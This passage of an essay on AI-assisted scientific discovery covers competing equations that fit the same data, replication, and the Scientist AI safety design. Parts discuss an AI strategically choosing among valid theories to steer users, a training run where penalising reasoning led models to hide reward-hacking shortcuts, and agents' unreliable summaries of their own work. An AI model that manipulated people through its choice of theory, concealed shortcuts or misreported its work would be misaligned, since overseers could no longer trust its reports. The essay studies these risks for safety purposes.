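The Friedmann equation fits both datasets better than the formula ranked above it. With the best constants for each, the supernova data are about 76 times as probable under the Friedmann equation as under its rival. It ranks lower only because it is longer, and the penalty for length is set without regard to the rest of physics. Read literally, (1 + z)² describes a universe with no matter or dark energy, only curved space. Bartlett and colleagues think it is more sensible to read the square as a compromise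 between the constant and cubic terms of the Friedmann equation.

The winning supernova equation seems to owe its success to a coincidence. At small z, (1 + z)^(1 + z) is close to 1 + z + z². The Friedmann equation gives 1 + 3Ωz + 3Ωz², where Ω is matter's share of the energy in today's universe. Ω is about a third, so the two expressions nearly match.

The competing equations give clearly different predictions only where there is little data. With rounded constants and H² set to 1 today, the equation that ranked best on the chronometer data is H² = (1 + z)², and the Friedmann equation is H² = 0.7 + 0.3(1 + z)³. At z = 2 they give 9 and 8.8. Between z = 0 and z = 2 their expansion rates never differ by more than about 15%, while a typical chronometer measurement has an error of about 20%. At z = 9 they give 100 and 300.7.

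Bartlett and colleagues also used the Friedmann equation to simulate chronometer measurements. With today's errors, the search needed about 1,000 measurements before it ranked that equation first. The equation ranked below other equations on the 32 real measurements, but with so few, that would be expected even if it were exactly right.

Someone who saw only the winning formula would know none of this. A longer list might not help much either. At a tolerance of 3 nats, the chronometer set contains two formulas, neither of which is the Friedmann equation. That equation enters only at 7.12 nats, when the set has grown to 39. Ranking by fit alone doesn't bring it to the top. A slightly more general version of the equation was only the 829th most accurate formula on the chronometers and the 202nd on the supernovae. PySR and similar programs usually discard formulas that are not on the Pareto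 front, so their users might never see the equation that cosmologists have the strongest theoretical reasons to believe.

### A known law that lost

The same group tested what happens when the right answer is known. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, but a rival theory called MOND holds that gravity or inertia works differently at very low accelerations. MOND predicts that a star's acceleration equals the acceleration expected from visible matter when the expected value is high, and is proportional to the square root of the expected value when it is low.

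Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, searched about 22 million formulas for the relation between the two accelerations, using 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. Many formulas beat the ones that MOND's supporters use, and few of the best had the square root at low accelerations. This looks like evidence against MOND. But the researchers then simulated data from a MOND formula, with the same range and the same errors as the real measurements, and repeated the search. If g is the expected acceleration, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, the formula behind the simulated data was

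g / (1 − exp(−√(g/1.127)))

Fifteen other formulas ranked above it. The best of them, 0.0091 + 0.63·g + √g, led by 6.3 nats, or about 550 to 1.

| Expected acceleration g | True law | Top-ranked formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 662 |

The measurements stop at about 65, so the last row is an extrapolation. At high accelerations, the observed and expected accelerations should be equal, but most of the ten best formulas put the observed one at about 0.64 of the expected one. A reader shown any one of these formulas would have seen that constant with a fitted uncertainty of only about 0.003. This error bar assumes that the formula has the right form, so it leaves out the larger uncertainty about the form itself.

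Odds of 550 to 1 against a law that is true by construction also give us reason to doubt the odds of 1,240 to 1 against the Friedmann equation. Desmond and colleagues conclude that the galaxy data can neither establish nor rule out a law like MOND's. They argue that more measurements of the same kind would not be enough, because the leading rival also fits the simulated data slightly better than the true law does. Measurements over a wider range would help, for example from the outskirts of galaxies and from the centres of massive ones.

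### When no method can identify the law

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues worked out how much noise it takes before a constant becomes more plausible than the true law. The constant leaves the law's own variation unexplained. With N data points, noise of standard deviation s, and a law whose values have variance V over the observed range, that costs the constant about NV/(2s²) extra nats. The true law costs Δ extra nats for its structure and ½(k − 1)·ln N for its constants, if it has k of them. Setting the two costs equal gives the threshold:

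s ≈ √(V·N / (2Δ + (k − 1)·ln N))

Above this noise level, the constant has the shorter description on average, and no method can identify the law from the data alone. Take a law with V = 1, two constants and a structure that takes 10 nats more to describe than a constant's. With 100 points, it becomes unidentifiable when the noise exceeds about 2.0, and with 400 points, when it exceeds about 3.9. Quadrupling the data therefore roughly doubles the noise level at which the law becomes unidentifiable. Widening the range of the measurements usually helps too, because it increases V.

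The formula assumes that only y is noisy. Under that assumption, enough measurements will eventually identify the law, however noisy they are. The galaxy result need not conflict with this, because both accelerations in the galaxy data have errors. Desmond and colleagues found that their approximate treatment of those errors slightly biased the fitted constants.

The threshold is an upper limit, since some other formula may beat the true law before the constant does. In one test, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. Other formulas began to beat the true law on some datasets when the noise reached about 0.6, and they beat it on nearly all datasets above 2. Between those levels, the outcome depended on the random errors in each dataset.

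According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, all the formulas in the Rashomon set resemble the true one well below the threshold. A report that prints only one of them therefore hides little. Near the threshold, the set contains formulas that describe the same data in incompatible ways. They write that in real datasets this seems to be "the norm rather than the exception", citing three studies they took part in.

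Scientists can't calculate the threshold for a law they don't know, but they can copy the galaxy test by simulating data from the formula they are about to publish and checking whether the search returns it. If it doesn't, they have little reason to think the search would have returned the true law.

### Selection as influence

Suppose 32 theories explain some data equally well and someone has to choose one to report. Choosing one of 32 takes five yes-or-no decisions, since 2⁵ = 32, so the chooser has five bits of influence over what readers come to believe. If the theories cover every combination of answers to five practical questions, such as whether a drug is safe at double the dose and whether it is safe for children, the chooser can decide which answers the report gives to all five. Nothing in the report has to be false. The chosen theory fits the data, passes its test on held-out data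 and has consistent units, so an auditor who checks these will approve it.

How much the choice matters depends on what people use the theory for. If all 32 theories give the same answer to the question at hand, it doesn't matter which one they see. If only one implies that a dose is safe, a random choice would select it one time in 32, while a deliberate choice could select it every time. A looser tolerance also gives the chooser more influence. For the chronometers, a tolerance of 3 nats allows one bit of influence, because the set has two members, and 7.12 nats allows about 5.3 bits.

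Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated a related kind of selection in *Fairwashing* (2019). They started with opaque models that treated some groups unfairly when predicting people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Their program listed many short sets of rules that imitated a model, then looked for ones that matched most of its decisions but appeared considerably fairer. A company could pass off such rules as an honest explanation of an unfair model. Because the rules did not match the model perfectly, a regulator who could query it might find the discrepancies. When several theories fit the data equally well, the data contain no such discrepancy, so a biased choice among them is harder to catch. However, the researchers set the goal of the search themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an AI would do this unprompted.

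A misleading choice can happen by accident. When Desmond searched for theories of the universe's first moments with the penalty that favours familiar forms, the top-ranked formula still depended on which operations were allowed, which a reader might take for a technical detail. It was θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) when formulas could use squares, cubes and sines, and θ₀·φ^(θ₁/φ) when they could use general powers instead.

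People's preferences can also decide which equation is shown, sometimes for good reasons. Ferretti and colleagues said that they gave weight to physical interpretability when they chose their monsoon equation. A researcher who wants a publishable result, or a company that wants its drug approved, might have worse reasons and not disclose them. An AI can pick up such a preference from its instructions, as the coding agents did when researchers asked them for a "compelling" finding.

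To choose strategically which theory to show, an AI would have to know several good ones, predict how people would react to each, and have a goal that one of those reactions would serve. The Scientist AI is meant to have no such goal. A system that did have one could steer its users while passing every test of accuracy, so the possibility matters for safety even if it is unlikely at present.

A single report would look the same in all three cases. Many reports could reveal a pattern, because accidents should not consistently favour one side. Researchers could also run a system repeatedly on the same data and change only what they tell it about how people will use the result. If it more often selects a theory that implies a reactor is safe when told that a licence depends on the result, something other than the evidence is affecting its choice. This test would not distinguish a preference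 that people trained into the system from a goal of its own, and a system that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

### Showing the alternatives

The most direct remedy is to publish the whole set of equations. Bartlett and colleagues released all of theirs, so anyone who dislikes their penalty for length can rerank the formulas without repeating the search. This removes the influence of picking one winner, but the choice of symbols and maximum length still limits what the set can contain. Even an exhaustive search within those limits can strongly favor a few formulas and miss the right one. On the real galaxy data, the top five formulas held almost all the probability. But each had a sharp kink, probably because nine nodes were too few to express a smoother bend, so Desmond and colleagues doubted what the formulas implied at low accelerations.

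A full set may also be too large to read. Bartlett and colleagues started with 5.2 million formulas and still had 134,234 after merging duplicates. Reading one a minute for eight hours a day would take about 280 days, even though these formulas have only one input variable. For many kinds of model, nobody can list the full set. Poiret and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers have to sample it.

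But readers don't need every formula. Only 84 of the chronometer formulas lie within 8.7 nats of the best, and an expert could review those in an afternoon. Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, describe a program that reports several well-supported formulas instead of one. They designed it partly for small, noisy datasets, such as measurements of catalysts, where many formulas can compete. They also point out that formulas that look different may predict almost the same values over the observed range. A report could therefore group formulas by what they predict under the conditions where people plan to use them, and print one from each group. Whoever does the grouping regains some influence over which formulas readers see, so the full list should stay available for others to check.

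Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend averaging the set's predictions, weighting each formula by its probability, much as the Scientist AI would. As in the drug example, a rival with little weight hardly affects the result. If the chronometer winner and the Friedmann equation were the only candidates, odds of 1,240 to 1 in the winner's favor would give an average H² of 100.2 at z = 9, although the Friedmann equation predicts 300.7. Equal weights would give about 200, which neither formula predicts. An average is also a single number, so an auditor can learn little from it without the formulas.

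It is often more useful to report where the formulas in the set disagree. For the expansion of the universe, the report could say in one sentence that the best formulas agree up to a redshift of about 1 and diverge rapidly beyond it. A computer can find such disagreements among a hundred thousand formulas as easily as among ten, so this is the best remedy for large sets. Someone about to use a theory in new conditions could ask for the highest and lowest predictions there. The report would have to state its tolerance, since a tolerance of 3 nats would exclude the Friedmann equation. Even a narrow range of predictions could be wrong, because every formula in the set may share the same mistake.

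### Experiments that shrink the set

Disclosure shows people how much the data leave open, but only new evidence can settle it. An ideal experiment would rule out half the remaining theories and so remove one bit of the chooser's influence. Five such experiments would reduce 32 theories to one. As with the two drug theories, the best place to measure is where the rivals disagree most relative to the precision of the measurement.

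More precise measurements can help more than additional ones. In Bartlett and colleagues' simulations, halving the chronometers' errors reduced the number of measurements needed to identify the Friedmann equation from about 1,000 to a few hundred. Ten measurements were enough when the errors were 5%.

More data can also make the explanations of opaque models more alike. Poiret and colleagues trained different kinds of model on five public datasets, including medical and credit records, and used a standard method to estimate how much each input contributed to the predictions. These estimates varied widely between models with fewer than 128 samples, but agreed more as the number of samples increased.

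The variety of the data may matter as much as the amount. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained up to 1,000 neural networks that differed only in their random starting values. Each network learned a separate function for each physical system it saw, then predicted accelerations by combining 172 candidate terms built from that function's derivatives. The network used the same weights to combine the terms for every system, so it needed a single theory that worked for all of them.

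The researchers first trained the networks on a simple oscillator, whose acceleration equals minus its position. One network still used 42 terms to predict it, many of them equivalent for that system. The researchers then added a pendulum, gravity, an oscillator obeying special relativity and two invented systems, one at a time. In a network they followed closely, the number of important terms for the oscillator fell from 20 to 6 as they added the next three systems. Some networks that had predicted the early systems well failed on a later one, which showed that their theories fit only the earlier data.

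The type of theory that survived also changed. After training on the oscillator or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks had learned a function resembling the Hamiltonian, the sum of kinetic and potential energy. From the gravity problem onwards, most had switched to something like the Lagrangian, the difference between the two. Both are standard ways to write classical mechanics, and nothing in the simple systems favored the Lagrangian.

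Fu and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, with caveats. They do not find the switch away from the Hamiltonian form very surprising, because they supplied the data in coordinates that stop that form from fitting the harder systems well. The order of the systems influenced which terms survived. All the networks chose from the same 172 terms, and the researchers had only begun to try other designs. The experiment therefore supports using varied data to eliminate theories. The agreement between the networks is weaker evidence that the surviving theory is right, because none of them could have found a theory that needed a term outside those 172.

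## Does it matter that the process behind the theory is opaque?

Publishing rival theories and running new experiments help people judge a theory, but neither reveals how a system arrived at it. Duede argues that this often doesn't matter. An opaque network can suggest an idea, much as Kekulé said a dream suggested benzene's ring structure to him. If people then justify the idea by other means, they don't need to know how the network works.

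Duede's clearest example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic descriptions of a knot trained a network to predict one algebraic number, the knot's signature, from its geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a link probably existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input and guessed a formula from the three inputs that mattered most. Some specially constructed knots were counterexamples to their first guess. They corrected it and proved a theorem that limits how far twice the signature can differ from a quantity they called the natural slope, and the proof doesn't depend on the network.

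The other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the best existing theory had a 58% chance of ranking the first as more likely to have one, while a neural network had an 85% chance. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. They used this finding to revise the theory. In Duede's view, the revised theory is justified by its consistency with physics and its better predictions, regardless of how the network made its forecasts.

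This case is less secure because it has no proof. The network learned from recorded earthquakes, so quantities that match its forecasts will tend to match those earthquakes too. Successfully predicting the same earthquakes would therefore be weak evidence for the quantities. Duede's condition is that people justify an idea by means distinct from those that produced it. Here, that would require testing the quantities on earthquakes that weren't used to train the network or choose the quantities.

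Duede also accepts that opacity matters when people treat a network's output as a finding in itself, as with a predicted protein structure, or base a medical decision on it. Accuracy on past cases gives the output some support, but Duede thinks most disciplines require more.

### How much testing is enough?

A valid proof settles a theorem whoever proposed it. Tests of an empirical theory are less conclusive, so how likely a theory is to be true after passing one depends partly on where it came from. Suppose a laboratory test always passes a true formula and passes a false one 5% of the time. If half the formulas that an experienced physicist proposes are true, one that passes is about 95% likely to be true. If only one in 1,000 of a search program's formulas is true, one that passes is about 2% likely to be true. The program's formula would have to pass four independent tests of this kind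 to be at least 95% likely to be true.

Someone who knows nothing about the process can't tell how much testing is enough, but they can learn about it without following its steps. They could run the program on problems with known answers and count how often it is right, which would give them a rough initial estimate of its accuracy on similar problems. An opaque process with a long record may therefore be easier to judge than a transparent one that nobody has tried.

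### What went into the pendulum laws

A track record can mislead if the process had help that its users don't know about. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Science, 2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported that their symbolic regression program had found laws of motion in recordings of moving objects, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). They wrote that it did so "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argue that this appears to be false, because the rule for scoring formulas had physics built into it.

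The program looked for formulas whose value stays constant as the object moves, as energy does. Hillar and Sommer first prove that the published scoring rule for systems with several variables, as they read it, gives every formula the same score. Such a rule could not have guided a search, so they reconstruct one that could have produced the results. For a weight of unit mass on a spring, with position x, velocity v and acceleration a, their reconstruction favours any formula f that satisfies

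a·(∂f/∂v) ± v·(∂f/∂x) = 0

Here ∂f/∂v is how fast f changes with velocity when position stays fixed, and ∂f/∂x is how fast f changes with position when velocity stays fixed. The spring pulls the weight back with acceleration −kx, where k is the spring's stiffness. With the plus sign, the energy ½v² + ½kx² satisfies the equation because the two terms, −kxv and +kxv, cancel. With the minus sign, the Lagrangian ½v² − ½kx² satisfies it and the energy does not. One sign in the scoring rule determines which law the program finds, and a reader of the finished formula would not see that anyone had chosen it. Schmidt and Lipson did mention in their supplement that changing signs could have this effect.

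According to Hillar and Sommer, the plus version encodes a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a standard form of classical mechanics, and the minus version encodes Newton's second law. The accusation is weaker for the spring than for more complicated systems. The spring has one moving part, so the plus version requires only that f stay constant, which was already the program's search target. With several parts, the plus version can require the terms for one coordinate and its velocity to cancel separately from the rest, which follows from Hamilton's equations but not from constancy alone.

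One published result fits the reconstruction. The minus version finds a Lagrangian only if the kinetic energy is a sum of squared speeds, each multiplied by a constant. A double pendulum's kinetic energy is more complicated, and Schmidt and Lipson's program found the pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian. Still, Hillar and Sommer were inferring what the program did, and *Science* rejected their comment.

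Even if this criticism is right, the pendulum laws are still correct. Anyone can film a double pendulum, use the formula to calculate its energy at each moment and see that the energy stays constant, apart from a slow loss to friction. Duede's argument therefore holds for the laws. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to use the program on a system that nobody understands, such as a living cell. If the score already favoured Hamiltonians, success with pendulums is weak evidence of how well the program would do where Hamilton's equations don't apply.

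### Evidence from the same source

In both of Duede's examples, people assembled the data and decided what would count as support. An AI agent may do both itself. It can choose the experiments, discard some records, write the analysis and then present the theory with the evidence for it.

Suppose the true drug level at drip rate x is 3x/(8 − x), but an agent proposes the formula x²/5. It offers accurate measurements at rates up to 5, and its formula fits them all to within 0.25. At a rate of 7, the formula predicts a level of 9.8, but a doctor who measured it would find 21. This can happen even if the agent is honest. In the invented world where the force reversed over time, Claude Opus 4.7 kept choosing short experiments because the early ones had seemed to confirm its formula.

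Readers can protect themselves by choosing some of the tests. If they can't, they need a full record of the experiments the agent ran and the data it dropped, because agents' own summaries of their searches are unreliable. Providing that record requires some openness about the process, but the network itself can stay opaque.

### Stated beliefs and the beliefs behind an answer

A written theory can justify only what someone derives from it. A guardrail has to give a probability of harm for each new action, usually too quickly for anyone to derive it from the theory by hand. Its users therefore rely on the system for these probabilities, and opacity matters in that case by Duede's own account.

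Paul Christiano and colleagues described the underlying difficulty in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has learned even where people can't check the answer. Suppose engineers train a network to predict a chemical plant's future gauge readings, then train it to answer "Is the tank leaking?" using inspectors' answers as the standard. The network could score perfectly by reporting its own best estimate or by predicting what an inspector would conclude from the gauges. The two methods give different answers only when the gauges mislead the inspectors, and the training data have no correct answers for those cases. If a gauge later sticks, a network that imitates inspectors will answer "no leak", even if it has information that points to a leak.

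A theory that a system prints is one of its stated beliefs, so it too can differ from what the system's answers depend on. For example, a system could print the theory that the body removes a fixed fraction of the drug every hour, while its answers depend on something closer to the saturation theory. A reader could catch this by working out what the printed theory implies for a particular dose and comparing that with the system's answer. But this check works only for questions people can work out themselves, and they need the system most for questions they can't.

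Training can widen the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally reaching the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to score well without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
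|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | 11.2% to 36.4% |

A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

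This was one small run, but other researchers had already warned about the problem. The title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) states the basic point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading models' reasoning as one safety measure among several, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it less useful.

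Written reasoning is closer to a scientist's rough notes than to a finished theory, but theories could come under the same pressure. If developers reward a system for theories that reviewers find sensible, it may learn to write sensible theories while basing its answers on something else. Imitative generalisation also rewards plausible text, but it has some protection because people make the predictions from the text themselves, so a text that omits what matters will score badly.

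### Explanation traces in the Scientist AI

In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues try to narrow this gap by making the stated beliefs part of the calculation. As in the 2025 design, the training data record a claim only as something someone said, but record direct measurements and proved theorems as facts.

A component called the Explainer then proposes unobserved statements that could account for the records. When a record contains somebody's claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The system therefore has to estimate both how likely the claim is to be true and how likely someone was to make it, and users can ask about either. At the chemical plant, "the tank is leaking" and "an inspector would report a leak" would be separate statements, each with its own probability.

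The system can answer a question directly or through such statements. When it uses statements, the Explainer suggests relevant ones, the predictor (the network that estimates probabilities) evaluates them, and the system averages over the possibilities to produce its answer. It can return the statements with the answer as an explanation trace.

For the drug at 200 milligrams, a trace would show that the 45.5% risk of poisoning came from a 50% chance that an enzyme with limited capacity removes the drug, a 90% risk if it does, and a 1% risk if it doesn't. To report 5% instead, the system couldn't simply change the final figure, because training penalises answers that don't follow from the stated probabilities. It would have to lower the 50% to about 4.5%, or the 90% to 9%, and a reader of the trace could question either figure. Either change would also tend to make the system worse at predicting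 other data about the enzyme, which training penalises too.

This is better than an explanation written after the answer, because the statements have to help with prediction. But it gives less protection when the system answers directly. Bengio and colleagues also say that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". The network may encode beliefs that it cannot express as statements. They worry most that something inside the network could learn to pursue a goal and produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

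### A bound that doesn't depend on readers

Their formal safety argument is meant to hold even if that problem is never fully solved. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would make some serious harm more likely than a chosen threshold allows. They prove, under stated conditions, that

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The definition of R sorts all possible predictors into bands by how badly they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

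Neither quantity depends on anyone reading a theory or a trace, so the bound would be the same if the system never showed people its theories. The bound depends on how developers train the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would need many coordinated errors, or very large ones. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail wrongly approves 40 separate steps, and a predictor chosen at random from some band has a 10% chance of approving each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves all 40 is one in 10⁴⁰. If a single flaw causes all of them, such as a blind spot for one type of chemical, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The argument therefore depends heavily on how rarely one flaw causes many dangerous errors. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this to be rare, but they don't measure it.

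They expect C to be modest because of a requirement they call consequence invariance. Training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers, although the predictor may still learn to predict those effects. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they shared a feature that helps with accuracy. The bound assumes that such accidents have a limited effect.

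Auditors could check part of the process behind an AI's theories. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a network is transparent even though the trained network is opaque. An auditor with access to the developer's code and records could check whether, and where, user feedback enters the training. Unlike testing a published equation, this requires the developer's cooperation.

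The bound also leaves out some of the risks users would care about most. It compares the predictor with an ideal reasoner that has the same data, so it does not cover honest mistakes. If no record shows that the enzyme can saturate, a perfectly honest predictor might still call the 200-milligram dose safe. The bound also does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says the chance of a dangerous system is "extremely small" under stated conditions, and describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

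### Objections to the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that any capable system with a lasting goal, even accurate prediction, may try to gain influence. A predictor could make its forecasts come true by steering events. They reply that training uses a fixed set of data, so a predictor gets no credit for a forecast that its own use made true. Later records of what happened can enter only the data for a new training run. They also bar developers from choosing between versions of a predictor by how well each did after release. Commercial pressure could make that rule hard to keep, because a company that trains five versions and sells the one its customers like best has selected a predictor for its consequences.

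Another objection is that, outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data would be claims rather than established facts. The system might then learn little about what makes a statement true in politics or everyday life, and fall back on what people usually say. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to consider the truth of every claim, which gives the predictor practice in all subjects. They also expect a single fact to explain many people's claims more simply than a separate reason for each claim would. They treat this as an assumption that needs to be tested experimentally.

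*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique of the earlier proposal, raises a problem that honest answers would not solve. Someone could ask how to cure cancer, and the best answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The 2026 design partly addresses this, because its guardrail also estimates the harm an answer could cause and can withhold the answer. But this protection depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and the bound does not cover what the agent would do if someone built it.

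The same critic argues that a system can't learn causes without acting. Two things may occur together because one causes the other or because a third causes both, and it is often impossible to tell which from passive data. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes, so the system could learn a good deal from human writing. The critic answered that such a system would be an index of existing knowledge rather than a scientist.

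The objection is too strong if the data include experiments. In a drug trial, doctors assign the drug at random, and a system that reads the results can learn about causes from the doctors' actions without acting itself. If no existing experiment answers a question, the system could suggest a new experiment, but people would have to decide whether to run it.

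## What does testing by a separate laboratory add?

When an AI system suggests an experiment, the value of the result depends partly on who runs the experiment. In an independent replication, the people testing a claim don't share data, code or interests with the people who made it. Much of what scientists call replication shares at least one of these with the original work, so it can repeat the original mistake.

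### Four ways to repeat a finding

Suppose a team publishes the drip formula, 3x/(8 − x), along with its hospital records and its search program. Other researchers could repeat the work in four ways.

| What they do | Errors this can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on the same records | Typing mistakes, missing files, unreported steps done by hand | Anything wrong with the records or the method |
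| Search the same records again with another program | A formula chosen through one program's luck or selection rule | Noise and faults in the records |
| Refit the constants to another hospital's records | A form that suits only the original data, constants that vary between places | Faults common to both hospitals' records |
| Run a new experiment with other staff, patients and instruments | Faulty instruments, unusual patients, dropped records, wishful choices | Mistakes that both groups make |

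If the hospital's blood test reads 10% too high, the 3 in the formula should be about 2.7. Rerunning the code or repeating the search would still return 3. Refitting the formula to another hospital's records would give 2.7, but the researchers might attribute the change to differences between the patients. In a new experiment, they could send samples from the same patients to both laboratories and find the faulty test.

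### What a second test is worth

Suppose search programs propose 1,000 laws, of which 50 are true. A test passes 80% of true laws (its power) and 5% of false ones. It passes 40 true laws and about 48 false ones, so 46% of the 88 laws that pass are true. A second, independent test of the same quality passes 32 of the 40 true laws and two or three of the false ones, which raises the share of true laws to 93%. Together, the two tests also reject 18 of the 50 true laws.

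Each pass multiplies the odds that a law is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 16 to 19 after the first pass, and reach 256 to 19 after the second. The second multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. In the table, we assume that some of the false laws passed the first test because of a flaw that the second test shares, so they are certain to pass again.

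| False passes due to the shared flaw | False laws left after two tests | Share of remaining laws that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 93% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 82% |
| 50% | 24.9 | 56% |
| All | 47.5 | 40% |

In the last row the second test does harm, because it removes no false laws and loses eight true ones.

Separate laboratories can make the same error even when they share no equipment. Cornelio and colleagues recall that the astronomer Walter Adams claimed in 1924 to have confirmed the gravitational redshift, the stretching of light as it escapes a star's gravity, although both the measurements and the theoretical assumptions were flawed. Adams had measured light from Sirius B and found a shift of about 20 kilometres a second, as Arthur Eddington had predicted. Joseph Moore got nearly the same value at another observatory in 1928, but the accepted figure today is about 80. Both astronomers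 knew what answer to expect, and glare from Sirius A, a far brighter star beside Sirius B, could contaminate both sets of measurements.

Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, found that replications were less likely to succeed when they shared no author with the original study. Original authors may know better how to run the experiment, or their interest in the result may make them more likely to see it again.

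### A formula for perovskites

Other laboratories can easily test a short formula. Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2019) published a good example in *New tolerance factor to predict the stability of perovskite oxides and halides*. Perovskites are crystals with the composition ABX₃, in which six X atoms surround each B atom and the larger A atoms fill the gaps. Some make excellent solar cells, but many compounds with this composition take a different structure. Since 1926 chemists have used Victor Goldschmidt's tolerance factor, a ratio of the atoms' sizes, to predict which compounds will form perovskites.

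Bartel and colleagues searched about three billion expressions for a better one and chose

τ = r_X/r_B − n_A·(n_A − (r_A/r_B)/ln(r_A/r_B))

Each r is the radius of an ion (a charged atom) and n_A is the charge on A. A value below 4.18 predicts a perovskite. The formula classified 92% of 576 known compounds correctly, compared with 74% for Goldschmidt's factor. It was also right for 91% of 1,034 compounds outside the training data. Other laboratories had determined the structures of those compounds over many decades, so the measurements were independent of the search for the formula. But Bartel and colleagues ran the test themselves. Most of the compounds were also perovskites, so it was a better test of whether the formula identifies perovskites than of whether it rules out other structures.

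All the compounds in the training data were oxides or halides. The table shows the formula applied to four compounds that contain nitrogen or sulfur instead, using standard ionic radii.

| Compound | τ | Prediction | Structure found by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaWN₃ | 1.74 | Perovskite | Perovskite |
| BaZrS₃ | 4.11 | Perovskite | Perovskite |
| BaTiS₃ | 4.48 | Other | Other |
| CaZrS₃ | 4.55 | Other | Perovskite |

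Talley, Perkins and colleagues first reported making LaWN₃ as a perovskite in 2021, in *Synthesis of LaWN3 nitride perovskite with polar symmetry*. The 2019 formula correctly predicts this result, and nobody could have tuned it to fit. But Goldschmidt's older factor makes the same prediction, so the result is no reason to prefer the new formula. Their predictions differ for CaZrS₃, where Goldschmidt's factor is right, and for BaTiS₃, where the new formula is right.

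Four compounds are too few to rank the two formulas. A broader study, *Rethinking tolerance factor analysis for chalcogenide perovskites* (Turnley, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2024), found that predictions from tolerance factors had not matched experiments on compounds of sulfur and selenium. Atoms in these compounds share electrons more than the standard radii assume, so the study adjusted the radii. A written formula made it easier for outsiders to see which quantity to correct, although people could have discovered an opaque classifier's failures just as easily.

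### Adam and Eve

Kramer and colleagues call Adam the first robot scientist because it automated both proposing and testing hypotheses. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) describe its work in *The Automation of Science*. Biologists knew of some reactions in yeast but not which genes were responsible for them. Adam used a model of yeast's chemistry and records of genes in other organisms to propose candidates. It then grew yeast strains that each lacked a candidate gene, added chemicals related to the reaction, and measured whether growth changed as predicted.

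Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistically significant support for 12. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed a 5% threshold by chance. King and colleagues then checked some of the conclusions by hand, in part by purifying proteins and measuring directly whether they catalysed the reaction. A fault in Adam's growth measurements would not have affected that test, but the people who ran it had also built Adam.

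The most independent support came from earlier published work by other laboratories. In that work, King and colleagues found strong evidence that six of the 20 hypotheses were correct. The other laboratories had already identified the genes in question, but the database Adam used did not include their results. The earlier work made the six findings less novel but more trustworthy.

Eve, Adam's successor, looks for drugs. It found that triclosan, an antibacterial once common in toothpaste, blocks DHFR, an enzyme that malaria parasites need. Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018) report four lines of evidence for this in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action of triclosan*. Using several methods guards against a fault in any one of them. But Eve's developers co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent replication either.

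### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to mix and heat powders, and software to identify the products from how they scatter X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

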